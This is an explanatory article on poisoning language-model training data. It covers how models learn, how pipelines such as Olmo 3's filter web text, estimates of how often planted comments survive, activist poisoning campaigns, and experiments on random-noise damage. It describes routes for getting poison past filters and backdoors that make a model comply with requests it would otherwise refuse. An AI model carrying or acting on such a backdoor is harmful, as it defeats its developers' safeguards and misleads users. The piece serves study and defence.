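# Poisoning a language model's training data with nonsense, and whether the corrupted part can be isolated

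## What data poisoning is and how a model learns from text

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data to change what a machine-learning model learns. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), applies the term when an adversary controls part of the training data, whether by inserting or modifying samples. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are trained mainly on text from the web, along with books and other curated sources. Much of this text comes from people the developer has never dealt with, and some opponents of AI see that as an opportunity. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes campaigns to feed future models bad material until they become less useful. We need to define "nonsense", "irrational" and "apart" before we can answer whether enough nonsense would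 make a model irrational, or whether the model or its developer could keep the nonsense apart from everything else the model has learned.

Data poisoning predates today's chatbots. NIST dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) describes an attack on a type of classifier that separates two classes of items with a boundary. The classifier had to distinguish two handwritten digits, and adding one crafted image to a training set of 100 raised its error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. In 2016, Microsoft took its Twitter chatbot Tay offline 16 hours after launch, when it had begun posting racial slurs and conspiracy theories that some users seem to have taught it on purpose.

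### How a model learns

A language model assigns a probability to each token that might come next in a text. A token is usually a word or part of a word. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given the words "So long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step.

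The probabilities come from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token of a huge body of text. Nobody has to mark the answers, because the text already contains them. At each position the training program looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, and computes the loss:

L = −(average of log p(next token given the text so far))

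Suppose the text continues with "all the", and the model gave "all" a probability of 0.44 and then "the" a probability of 0.77. With natural logarithms, the two losses are 0.82 and 0.26, so L = 0.54. Perplexity is exp(L), here 1.72, which is about the uncertainty of choosing among 1.72 equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both loss and perplexity. If the text had continued with "that" instead of "all", the loss at that position would have been 2.53. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, no model can get its average loss on uniformly random tokens below log 50,000, or 10.8, which is a perplexity of 50,000. Jurafsky and Martin warn that perplexities are hard to compare between models that split text into tokens differently.

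Predicting text in this way teaches a model more than grammar. To predict the end of "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is", it helps to know that Virginia Woolf wrote the book. But the loss measures only how well the model's predictions match the training text, whether or not that text is true. If 90 of every 100 such sentences in the corpus end with Woolf and 10 with E. M. Forster, and each name counts as one token, the loss is lowest when the model gives Woolf a probability of 0.9 and Forster 0.1. The same probabilities would minimize the loss if Forster had written the book.

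After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model by training it on a smaller, chosen dataset that shapes how it behaves. For a typical chatbot, Jurafsky and Martin divide fine-tuning into training on instructions paired with good responses and training on people's preferences between two responses. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, used 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining and 45 billion in post-training, the stage that turns the model into an assistant. Between these stages, the developers trained the base model on 100 billion tokens of higher-quality text, much of it mathematics and code, according to the *Olmo 3* (2025) paper. An attacker can poison the data at any of these stages. Publishing a web page is a natural way to get text into the pretraining data. Instruction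 and preference data often come from large numbers of human contributors, whom NIST also counts as a possible source of poisoned data.

### Why there is no shelf of books inside

It is tempting to picture the trained model as a library, from which a librarian could take out the bad volume. What training leaves behind is a long list of numbers, the parameters (or weights), which together determine every probability the model produces. The training program takes a batch of text, computes the loss, works out for each parameter which direction of change would reduce it, and moves the parameters a small step that way:

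new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient of L

The gradient is the list of those directions and their steepness. As Jurafsky and Martin write, "Training adjusts all the weights of the network." A document therefore shifts a great many weights slightly, and its effect is mixed with those of the other text in its batch. The model uses the same weights for recipes, case law and Portuguese. Each later step starts from the shifted weights and would have been different without the document, so even a developer who had recorded the exact step a bad document caused could not simply subtract it at the end. The sure way to remove the document's influence is to retrain without it, starting from a point before it came in.

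A single book of 100,000 words is perhaps 130,000 tokens, or about one part in 45 million of Olmo 3's pretraining text.

The library picture is partly right, because models do memorise some passages. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that models can reproduce these passages verbatim, in part or in whole, and that larger models memorise more. A model may also keep giving out someone's personal details after that person has removed them from the web. So a document can be recoverable from a model's parameters without having a location there that anyone could look up and erase.

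Many chatbots also search the web when a user asks something, and add what they find to the user's question before the model answers. A bad page that reaches a model only through search does harm only while it is in the input, so deleting or blocking the page stops the harm. Data poisoning, as the term is used here, concerns text that has already changed the model's parameters.

### What attackers want, and what they feed in

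An attacker may want the model to get worse at everything. NIST calls this availability poisoning, because a sufficiently degraded system is no longer available for its purpose. In an early example, researchers wrote spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail. A spam filter trained on it learned to associate those words with spam and blocked more legitimate mail. Other attackers want a targeted change, such as a wrong answer about one company, without affecting anything else. NIST describes targeted poisoning as notoriously hard to defend against. Campaigners who hope to make AI useless want general degradation, which is easier to notice because standard performance measures usually fall sharply.

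The corrupted text itself comes in four kinds, and results for one kind do not carry over to another.

Gibberish has no meaning or grammar. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, made gibberish by drawing token numbers at random from the vocabulary of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and added the resulting sequences to clean web text. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) put random tokens inside real documents, either between the existing tokens or in place of them. A few tokens are enough to tell a passage of pure noise from ordinary text, but scattered noise breaks up the sentences the model is supposed to learn from.

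Junk text is readable but has little value, like clickbait or trivial social media posts. Its grammar may be good, so a model can learn to predict it, and in doing so learns to write clickbait. Ru and colleagues separate such low-quality text from random noise for a similar reason. They expect more training on low-quality text to make a model worse, but did not find that more training on noise did so.

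False text, such as the Forster sentences above, is fluent and well formed but makes untrue claims. Nothing in the grammar shows that the sentences are false, and a reader who doesn't know who wrote the book can't spot them.

The last kind is a document that contains a trigger, a particular cue such as an odd phrase. It is meant to plant a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains the trigger. The behaviour might be gibberish, a false answer or, in a case NIST cites, compliance with requests that the model would otherwise refuse. The attack has no effect until someone supplies the trigger, so the model may pass every ordinary test.

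Quantity needs as much care as kind. The poison rate is the share of training tokens that is corrupted. If that share is α, the average loss over the whole corpus is

L = α × (loss on corrupted text) + (1 − α) × (loss on clean text)

When α is tiny, the corrupted text has little weight in the total, so a rare falsehood about a famous book is unlikely to outweigh thousands of correct statements. But if a phrase occurs only in the poisoned documents, those documents alone determine what the model should predict next. The number of poisoned documents can then be more informative than their percentage of the training data, and experimenters have planted backdoors with about 250 documents.

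### What "irrational" could mean

People who say poisoning would make a model irrational may mean different kinds of failure, and a model can have one without the others.

Incoherent output, in which the words don't make sense together, is the crudest kind. Researchers can have readers rate it or compute its perplexity with a separate, clean model. Either way, they have to hold the settings for picking tokens constant because, as Jurafsky and Martin point out, even a sound model produces weird sentences if the program samples freely from its many improbable tokens.

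Tests with known answers can measure whether a model's reasoning has weakened. The widely used MMLU has 15,908 multiple-choice questions on knowledge and reasoning in 57 subjects. Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores about 25%, and a model that fell to that level would have lost the knowledge and reasoning it tests. Because the questions in public tests are on the web, they can end up in the training data, which inflates the score.

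Saying that a model has a false belief is shorthand for saying that it tends to give a false answer. Researchers can measure this tendency by asking the question in several wordings and counting the errors, or by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to competing answers, such as Woolf and Forster. Unpoisoned models also make false statements, so these measures mean little until researchers compare them with those for a similar model trained on clean text.

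Contradictory judgements come closest to what philosophers call irrationality. A model might agree that the Danube is longer than the Rhine and then agree that the Rhine is longer than the Danube. Or it might assign a probability of 0.7 to a claim and 0.6 to its denial, when the two should add up to 1. Accuracy tests can miss these contradictions, because a model with a respectable average score might still contradict itself whenever the wording changed. Nor does a low score imply contradiction, since a model could do badly in geography by giving thoroughly false but consistent answers about European rivers.

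Training loss doesn't settle the matter either. Ru and colleagues report a case where the model with the lower next-token loss was 1.5% less accurate on later tasks. Loss can help detect problems during training, but claims about a model's reasoning or beliefs need to be tested directly.

### Three senses of isolation

The question of whether a model can keep nonsense separate also has more than one meaning, and the model itself does the separating only in the first sense below.

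Isolation by context means that the model learns the corrupted material but reproduces it only in contexts like those where it appeared in training. The loss gives a reason to expect some isolation, because each probability the model assigns depends on the preceding text. In the earlier example of 100 sentences about *A Room of One's Own*, if nothing distinguishes the 10 false ones, the best the model can do is assign 0.9 to Woolf and 0.1 to Forster, for an average loss of 0.33. If all 10 appear on pages with the same unusual heading, and none of the others do, a model can bring the loss down to zero by predicting Forster under that heading and Woolf everywhere else. Training therefore pushes the model towards keeping the two apart. This example is idealised, and experiments are needed to show how far a real network behaves this way. The falsehood also remains in the parameters, where any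 input that resembles the unusual pages can trigger it. A backdoor works by the same mechanism, except that the attacker has chosen the heading.

Isolation by parameters confines what the model learns from corrupted text to a known part of the network, which the developer can switch off. Ordinary pretraining does not produce such a part, since each step may change every weight, so the developer has to arrange for it during training. Some fine-tuning methods already do something similar, leaving the original network unchanged and training only a small set of added weights. Although a developer who could identify every corrupted document could leave them all out of training, isolation still requires some way to tell, for at least part of the corpus, which documents belong in the removable weights.

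A developer who discovers bad data only after training can try unlearning, which means changing the trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen that data. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that the model should still perform well on the rest of the data. The standard is a model retrained without the bad text, and unlearning tries to come close to that for much less money. Another survey, *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), concludes that selective forgetting is possible but that most methods sacrifice some practicality, completeness or robustness. The motives it lists for unlearning are mainly privacy, copyright, efficiency and ethics. A developer who suspects that a corpus contained nonsense often does not know exactly what to look for, unlike someone who wants to remove a phone number.

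## How corrupted text reaches a training corpus, and what filtering removes

Corrupted text can change a model's parameters only if it gets into the training data, and most of the text that crawlers collect never does. The developers of Olmo 3 started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their pretraining mix contained 3.15 billion web documents, about one for every 80 in the crawl. The *Olmo 3* paper describes each step of the selection, so we can work out where each of the four kinds of corrupted text would probably be removed. Most of what follows about them is inference from how the filters work, because the paper doesn't count deliberate poison separately from the other text the filters removed.

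### From web page to training batch

Common Crawl publishes periodic snapshots of the web, and the Olmo 3 team used 104 of them, ending in December 2024. Many sites keep crawlers out by limiting how often a visitor can load pages, or with a robots.txt file, which lists the pages crawlers should not visit. But a crawler collects whatever is on the pages it can load, so all four kinds of corrupted text can get in at this stage.

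A program called Resiliparse then extracted the text from each page's code and discarded menus and other boilerplate. This step does not remove corrupted text in the body of an article. Next, the team used simple rules to remove pages that came from known spam or adult sites, were too short or too long, had too many symbols or too few letters, kept repeating themselves, or contained common spam phrases. A language classifier dropped whatever did not look like English. Together with some sentence-level rules, these filters cut the collection by 84.6%, to 38.8 billion documents.

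The filters usually remove pages of gibberish, because a page of random bytes has too few letters and a page of random words is unlikely to be identified as English. Random tokens scattered through a real article are harder to catch, because the filters assess the document as a whole and most of it is still normal text. Clickbait usually has normal words and punctuation, so the filters remove it mainly when its site is on a blocklist or it uses stock spam phrases. They do not check for signs of false text or a trigger.

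The team then removed duplicates. Exact copies made up 67% of the remaining documents. The team also deleted near-identical documents, such as the same article with a different header, and cut long passages that recurred across the collection, keeping at least one occurrence of each. That left 9.7 billion documents. *CuraWeb* (2026), which describes another English corpus made from Common Crawl, reports a steeper drop, from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion, after the removal of exact copies alone. If a campaign posts the same text on thousands of sites, the training data may therefore contain it only once. This applies to all four kinds, although different wordings of the same false claim do not count as duplicates.

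A quality classifier filters out much of the junk. The Olmo 3 team trained one to distinguish a set of good examples, including explanations and conversations with chatbots, from a sample of ordinary web text. Trivial posts should score low, but a clear, confident, false explanation could score high, because the classifier measures resemblance to the good examples and cannot check facts.

Only some pipelines try to judge whether text is true. *CORTEX* (2026) compares several pipelines and marks two, DCLM and C4, as lacking any assessment of factual accuracy. Olmo 3's rule-based filtering closely follows DCLM's. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) used fine-tuned language models to score every document on several measures, including factual accuracy. Such scoring might catch a falsehood about a famous novel, but it is less likely to catch an invented claim about an obscure subject, because the scoring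 model may have no information about that subject.

The last step determines how much of each source goes into the training data and how often it is repeated. The Olmo 3 team sorted the web documents into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers, trained many small models on different mixtures of topics, and used the results to choose the proportions. Within each topic, documents with higher quality scores could appear more often. In one example from the paper, the worst 40% are dropped and the best 5% appear seven times, the maximum allowed. This reduces the share of gibberish and junk, but a false document that reached the top tier could also appear seven times.

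Developers also build on one another's corpora. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a small model whose pretraining mix of about 450 billion tokens combines four public sources. Its developers relied on the quality filters that the sources' creators had already applied and added only three of their own, one of which dropped empty documents. Corrupted text that the original filters missed would mostly have carried over.

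### How much planted text survives

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate the chance that planted text survives extraction and filtering and reaches a training corpus. Earlier work had concentrated on a few known sources. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could edit Wikipedia or buy expired web addresses that appeared in published datasets. Some of those datasets contain only addresses, not the files, so whoever buys an address controls what later developers download from it. Graf and colleagues point out that Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Olmo 3's collection, and that the earlier studies did not track planted text through extraction and filtering.

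They chose to study public comment sections, which exist on many unrelated sites and let outsiders add text to pages they do not own. Comments also tend to be part of the page's plain text, where a crawler can read them. Their analysis, HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it:

P(inclusion) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

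For the first, they looked for comment sections on 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl snapshot and found them on 3.4%. To avoid interfering with real sites, they then replaced comments in saved copies of the pages with their own text, short questions and answers averaging 37.5 words in total, and ran the pages through Olmo 3's tools. Extraction preserved 71.9% of the planted comments. Of the pages that still contained one, 28.8% passed the rule-based filters, 40.4% of those passed the English filters, and 47.1% of the remainder passed the quality filter. That is 5.5% for the three filters together, so the overall estimate is

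0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, which Graf and colleagues do not consider a significant difference. Filtering seems to have depended mostly on the page around the comment. In one test, a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia passed easily. The researchers also had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, revise comments over several rounds based on the filters' results, but survival did not improve significantly.

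In experiments, 250 poisoned documents have been enough to plant a backdoor. An attacker with a 0.13% success rate would have to try about 190,000 pages to get that many into a corpus, which Graf and colleagues think automated commenting could do. They also note that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's share, but the two figures are only loosely comparable because one is a share of crawled pages and the other is a share of documents left after filtering.

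The 0.13% estimate may be too high. The 3.4% includes every page with a detectable comment section, whether or not a stranger can post there. In another of the paper's tallies, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, about 23%, allowed posting without an account. Counting only those, and leaving the other probabilities unchanged, would reduce the estimate to about 0.03%. Moderators and bot protection would reduce it further, but the researchers did not test either on live sites. Other developers may filter more or less strictly than Olmo 3's.

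The same analysis ruled out online advertisements as a route. Among more than a million advertising slots on saved pages, the researchers found no text advertisements. Browsers load advertisements after the page itself, usually into frames whose contents do not become part of the page's text.

Graf and colleagues also tested how often different kinds of poison survive rephrasing, an extra step in which some developers have a language model rewrite web text into better prose. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, between 257 and 310 documents with each type of poison and asked it to paraphrase them in the style of Wikipedia. Random characters survived in 1.2% of the documents, an odd string meant as a trigger in 6.7%, and fluent claims that one company was better than another in 65.3%.

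Poisoned text that reaches the corpus may not affect the model. To test this, the researchers pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text containing planted comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then gave the models pairs of statements that differed only in which company they favoured, and recorded how often each model assigned a higher probability to the statement favouring the attacker's chosen company. A clean model with 1.3 billion parameters did so 52.5% of the time. A poison rate of 0.001% raised this to 63.7%, and a rate of 0.1% raised it to 71.5%. After fine-tuning on clean chat and safety data, the same two poisoned models scored 53.6% and 54.0%, against 51.3% for the clean one. Fine-tuning removed a smaller share of the effect in the smallest models.

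In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, 0.001% is 150 million tokens, or about three million comments of the length Graf and colleagues used. If each page has a 0.13% chance of inclusion, an attacker would have to try more than two billion pages. But the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on only about 52 billion tokens, so 0.001% of its corpus was about 10,000 comments. If the number of comments matters more than their share of the corpus, poisoning a large model would be far easier than the two-billion figure suggests. The experiment cannot show which matters more, because the number and the share rose together.

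Developers could make comments less useful for poisoning. Graf and colleagues suggest removing them before extraction or filtering them separately, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing snapshots of a page to see what users have added.

### Campaigns to poison AI

Poison Fountain, a project that began in January 2026, invites website owners to hide links to poisoned data in their pages so that AI companies' crawlers collect it. Its organisers write, in a statement quoted by Futurism, that they "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems." An insider told The Register that the poison consists of computer code with logic errors and other bugs, and that members of the project work for major American AI companies. Futurism reports no measured damage to any model and notes that companies might be able to filter the material out.

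Faulty code most resembles false text, because it can be well formed and still wrong. A classifier that recognises good prose would not find the bug. But a web page full of raw code may fail a filter that limits symbols, and the Olmo 3 team took most of its code from a curated collection of GitHub repositories. Bad code on an ordinary web page would be unlikely to get through a pipeline like that.

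Some poisoned text is meant only for scrapers that ignore a site's crawling rules. *Discourse Poison Fountain* describes an add-on that serves the project's text from discussion forums. By default, it also adds the poisoned pages to the forum's robots.txt file, so crawlers that obey the file skip them. The developer says that training on the text will make a model worse, but gives no measurements.

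Another campaign relies on fluent, absurd stories. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit forum, r/poison, that was created in January and gained 46,000 followers. Its members posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June 2026, and DuckDuckGo's AI search summary repeated the claim for a time. DuckDuckGo seems to have corrected it since. A Reddit spokesperson, who called the forum r/poisonai, said the company had taken no action against it because it was clearly satire. Robbie Ford of Monash University told AdNews that such attacks were "pretty effective", but the only result in the article is the search summary, which is not evidence that any model had learned the story.

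Influence campaigns also produce false or one-sided text, often in a more respectable form. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes reporting on a website that presented itself as an American think tank and published more than half a million words in nine days, apparently to make chatbots more likely to repeat pro-Israel arguments. According to a researcher at the Quincy Institute, an advertising firm created the site with money from the Israeli government. The column warns that such material becomes part of a model's training data, but it doesn't measure whether this site's text did. Half a million words is about 650,000 tokens, or about the length of five ordinary books.

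### Search results and trained parameters

In February 2026, Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, tested how easily he could get chatbots to repeat something he had made up. He published a page on his own website that ranked technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat, with himself in first place. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, he credited himself with 7.5 hot dogs at the 2026 South Dakota Hot Dog International, an event that does not exist. Germain told Scientific American in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that Google and ChatGPT were repeating his claims within 24 hours.

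That is far too fast for training. The newest web pages in Olmo 3's pretraining data were from December 2024, and pretraining the 32-billion-parameter version took about 47 days once the data were ready. Google's Gemini also reproduced Germain's text almost word for word, as a system might if it had just retrieved the page. Live search explains the episode better than Gizmodo's interpretation, which is that companies feed unvetted web text into their models.

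The false answers came from live search, so they could also disappear quickly. When Gizmodo tried the question later, Google replied that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot dog eating, and ChatGPT dismissed the story as misinformation after some prompting. Another journalist, Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider, published a rival page naming herself champion, but a chatbot still named Germain. He suspected that the BBC article and several blog posts about his claim had given it more weight in search.

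Corrupted search results can still do harm. Germain found that AI answers on medical products and personal finance drew on promotional material, in one case a fake study that a company had published. The same page can affect a chatbot's answers through search and also enter a later model's training data if a crawler collects it. The DuckDuckGo and hot-dog cases demonstrate only the effect through search.

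### How small a book is

A book can enter a training corpus as part of a book collection, or through a web page or free PDF that contains its text. According to *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026), Meta's Llama 2 learned from books as well as web text, and so did a suite of models trained on 300 billion tokens from The Pile, an older open corpus. Olmo 3's pretraining sources include no book collection except Wikibooks, a site of free textbooks. Its academic PDFs came from a crawler that did not bypass paywalls, so a book available only for sale would not have entered that way. A PDF of gibberish would have had to pass language checks much like those for web pages, which well-written falsehoods would have passed more easily.

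Either one would be tiny. FineWeb, an open web dataset, has about 15 trillion tokens according to *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025). A book of 130,000 tokens would make up

130,000 ÷ 15,000,000,000,000 ≈ 1 part in 115 million

To reach a poison rate of 1% in the 15-trillion-token corpus, a campaign would need to get 150 billion tokens, or about 1.15 million such books, into it. For JoyAI-LLM Flash, which trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, it would need about 1.6 million. Repetition helps only a little, since seven copies of one book would still be just one part in 16 million of the smaller corpus. Even the Wikipedia and Wikibooks text in Olmo 3's mix, equivalent to about 19,000 books, makes up only 0.04% of the mix's tokens.

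Smaller corpora are easier to affect. One book would make up one part in 2.3 million of the 300 billion tokens from The Pile, and 23,000 books would make up 1%. Graf and colleagues warn that planted text could more easily saturate the web in languages with little material online, and TechRadar makes a similar point about the narrow datasets behind some hospital and bank systems. A book on a subject that almost nobody else has written about can also have more influence than its size suggests.

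## What random gibberish does to a model

Filling a fifth of a 15-trillion-token corpus with gibberish would take about 23 million books of it. A poisoning campaign is unlikely to get that much past the filters, but researchers can add the noise themselves. Ru and colleagues did this when training models the size of GPT-2, and the damage was small even when gibberish made up a fifth of the data.

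### Training on up to one-fifth noise

The researchers started with OpenWebText, a cleaned collection of about 8 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They added random tokens until these made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the training data. They had noticed that gibberish on real websites uses some tokens far more than others, so they made about 100 tokens more frequent than the rest. They then trained a model with 124 million parameters on each mixture, and another on the clean text alone. Each run lasted 300,000 steps and processed about 197 billion tokens, so the clean model went through its text roughly 25 times.

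Each model's loss was measured on clean text held back from training. With 5% noise, the loss was about 0.2% higher than the clean model's, and with 20% noise it was about 1% higher. For a model with a clean loss of 2.9, a 1% rise would take the perplexity from 18.2 to 18.7. Training did not break down at any of these rates, and the loss kept falling throughout. The result was similar for a larger model with 774 million parameters, whose loss after 100,000 steps was 2.83 with 5% noise and 2.82 without.

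On text from Wikipedia and scientific papers, the models trained with noise had a lower loss than the model trained on clean data. Ru and colleagues suggest that some noise may make a model more robust, as other researchers have found with image classifiers, but they say the result needs more investigation. The lower loss could also be due to chance, because they trained only one 124-million-parameter model on each kind of data.

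### Accuracy on later tasks

Ru and colleagues also warn that random noise may make a model worse at later tasks, but their results support this only for an unusual type of noise. To test the claim, they froze each model, ran texts through it, and trained a small classifier on the numbers it produced. The classifiers identified the sentiment of film reviews in two tests and customer reviews in a third, and sorted newsgroup posts into 20 topics in a fourth. The researchers tried a linear classifier, which only computes weighted sums of its inputs, and a two-layer network, which can use more complicated patterns.

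| Noise in the training data | Average accuracy, linear classifier | Average accuracy, two-layer classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.16% | 71.02% |
| 1% | 71.28% | 71.55% |
| 5% | 71.13% | 70.93% |
| 20% | 71.26% | 71.26% |
| 5%, from a narrow band of tokens | 69.78% | 71.08% |

The average barely changed at 20% noise. It fell by about 1.4 points with noise that followed a bell curve centred on the middle of GPT-2's numbered token list. Some 2,000 tokens, or 4% of the vocabulary, made up about 95% of that noise. Yet the model trained on it had a lower loss on clean text than the one trained on 5% ordinary random noise.

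More than half of the drop came from one test, rating the sentiment of film reviews on a five-point scale. Accuracy there fell from 49.2% to 46.2%, while accuracy at sorting posts by topic rose slightly. The average did not fall with the two-layer classifier, so the model probably still contained the useful information, but in a form that was harder for a linear classifier to use. None of the four tests requires much reasoning. Differences of a few tenths of a point between single models also mean little.

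As a remedy, the researchers proposed training the classifier so that small random changes in its input have little effect on how it learns. This raised the narrow-band model's linear result from 69.78% to 70.67%. But it also raised the clean model's from 71.16% to 71.85%, so it seems to be more a general improvement than a way of undoing the noise.

### Why a model can learn both

To explain why the loss rose so little, Ru and colleagues describe the corpus as a mixture:

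P_mixed = α P_noise + (1 − α) P_clean

Here P_noise and P_clean are the probabilities of a given piece of text in the noise and in the clean data, and α is the share of noise. The paper assumes that clean and noisy text never share a beginning, so the tokens so far always show which of the two the model is processing. A large enough model could therefore use the context to keep them separate and learn both without compromise.

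Taken literally, the assumption is false, because random tokens can start out like a sentence by chance. But the overlap soon becomes negligible. Suppose that 5% of passages are noise, and that noise uses all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary equally often. Before the first token, the odds that a passage is noise are 1 to 19. Now suppose the first token is an ordinary one that has a probability of 0.05 in clean text. By Bayes' rule, we multiply the odds by the token's probability in noise and divide by its probability in clean text:

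(1 / 19) × (1 / 50,257) ÷ 0.05 ≈ 1 / 47,700

A second token like it lowers the odds that the passage is noise to about 1 to 120 million. A badly out-of-place token has the opposite effect. If its probability in clean text is one in 10 million, the odds become about 10 to 1, and a second such token raises them to about 2,000 to 1.

In principle, then, noise should barely raise the loss. An ideal model would have to reserve 5% of its probability for noise at the first token of a passage, which adds about 0.05 to the loss there and almost nothing at later tokens. Averaged over the 1,024-token passages the models worked on, the increase is about 0.00005 per token. The measured rise of 0.2% is about 0.006 for a loss of 2.9, more than a hundred times as much. Uncertainty about whether a passage will be noise therefore explains very little of the damage, and most of it must come from the way real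 networks train.

Noise scattered through real documents is harder to isolate because a model can't predict where the next random token will fall. If someone replaced 5% of the tokens in every document with random ones, the best possible model would have to reserve 5% of its probability for noise at every position. Its loss on clean text would rise by about 0.05 per token, a thousand times the ideal increase from separate noise. Readable junk is also hard to isolate, because clickbait and good journalism can begin with the same words.

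Ru and colleagues also allow for the possibility that a model can improve on noise only by getting worse on clean text. Let p_c be exp(−loss on clean text), which is a kind of average of the probabilities the model gives to the correct tokens, and let p_n be the same quantity for noise. Suppose that fitting the noise better lowers p_c by some amount d but raises p_n by only d/k. They prove that the noise leaves the best model unchanged as long as

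α ≤ k p_n / (p_c + k p_n)

The number k is the ratio of what a model loses on clean text to what it gains on noise. It is large because no model can predict random tokens much better than chance, so the gain on noise is very small. For example, if p_c is 0.055, p_n is 1/50,257 and k is 1,000, noise could make up about 27% of the training data before a model would gain overall by sacrificing any accuracy on clean text. In the experiments, k was well above 1, and the loss on the noise fell very slowly.

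The theory also predicts that more predictable noise should raise the loss on clean text less, because its p_n is higher. Results with the narrow-band noise confirmed this. Ru and colleagues apply the same reasoning to models that learn several languages from one corpus, where French could count as noise relative to English. They acknowledge that their proof applies only to the best possible model, which training may not find.

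### How damage grows with the poison rate

Two or three noise levels are too few to show how the damage would change if a campaign multiplied its output by ten. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied this with models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They trained the models on web text at a range of poison rates and compared each one with a clean model that had the same architecture, training schedule and total number of tokens. Their measure of damage was the relative rise in perplexity on clean text:

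D = (perplexity of poisoned model ÷ perplexity of clean model) − 1

A D of 0.03 means that poisoning raised the perplexity by 3%. Across the poison rates, D roughly followed a power law,

D ≈ C ε^a

where ε is the poison rate, and C and a are constants that the researchers fitted to the results. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, a power law is a straight line. Its slope is a, and C sets its height, or intercept. The fitted slopes were generally not whole numbers.

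Any extrapolation depends heavily on the exponent. The table compares three exponents, with 1.3 included only as an example of a fractional one. The last column is based on the assumption that a 10% poison rate raises perplexity by 10%.

| Exponent a | Damage from ten times the poison | Rise in perplexity at a 0.1% poison rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times as much | 0.1% |
| 1.3 | about 20 times as much | 0.025% |
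| 2 | 100 times as much | 0.001% |

With a higher exponent, a poisoning campaign gains more from each increase in scale, but the small amounts of gibberish that slip through a filter do less harm.

No single exponent fits all language models. When Halder and colleagues compared models at the end of their planned training, both the slope and the intercept were higher for larger models. A larger model can still be less vulnerable at low poison rates. In an invented example, a small model has C = 1 and a = 1, and a large one has C = 3 and a = 1.3. At a poison rate of 10%, perplexity would rise by 10% in the small model and 15% in the large one. At 0.1%, it would rise by 0.1% in the small model and 0.04% in the large one.

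The slope and intercept also changed during training. The exponent started near 1, then fell in the smaller models and rose in the larger ones. An exponent measured halfway through a run may therefore be wrong for the finished model.

Halder and colleagues laid out each poisoned document like a chat. The user's message was always the same small Japanese full stop repeated ten times, and the reply was text made from 256 random bytes. They inserted these documents between clean ones, so an ordinary article might come just before a poisoned document in the same training passage. Even then, the odd user message would come between the article and the gibberish and clearly signal what was coming. Ru and colleagues' assumption therefore holds here at least as well as it did in their own experiment. This layout can also teach a model to produce gibberish in response to a trigger, but D measures only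 the model's performance on clean text.

In another set of runs, the replies were French translations of English text. The damage again roughly followed a power law, even though French is meaningful text that a model can learn to predict.

### Why the exponent might be a fraction

Halder and colleagues prove that, under ordinary smooth conditions, a should be 2. Think of the loss on clean text as a valley, with the clean model at the bottom. For a single parameter θ whose best value is θ₀, the loss near the bottom is

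loss = lowest loss + (h / 2)(θ − θ₀)²

where h measures how sharply the valley curves. Poison adds a pull in some direction. If the loss on the poisoned text has slope g at θ₀, then for small ε the parameter settles at a distance of about εg/h from the bottom. The loss on clean text rises by

(h / 2)(εg / h)² = ε²g² / (2h)

Doubling the poison moves the parameter twice as far and raises the loss four times as much. The proof holds for any number of parameters, provided the losses are smooth and the clean model is at a local minimum of its training loss.

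Training often stops before the loss reaches a minimum. A small shift in the model's parameters then changes the loss roughly in proportion to the shift's size, which gives an exponent of 1. Halder and colleagues argue that this can't account for the fractional exponents in their larger models.

They get a fraction from heavy-tailed data, in which extreme values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. In their simplified model, the chance that a certain quantity exceeds t is t^(−q). With q = 2, one example in 100 exceeds 10 and one in 10,000 exceeds 100. These rare examples carry useful information. The learner is a form of linear regression that limits how much any one example can count, using a threshold τ. A low threshold discards some of the information in rare clean examples, while a high one gives each poisoned example more influence. When clean data are plentiful, the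 extra error is approximately

(A τ^(−(q − 1)) + B ε τ)²

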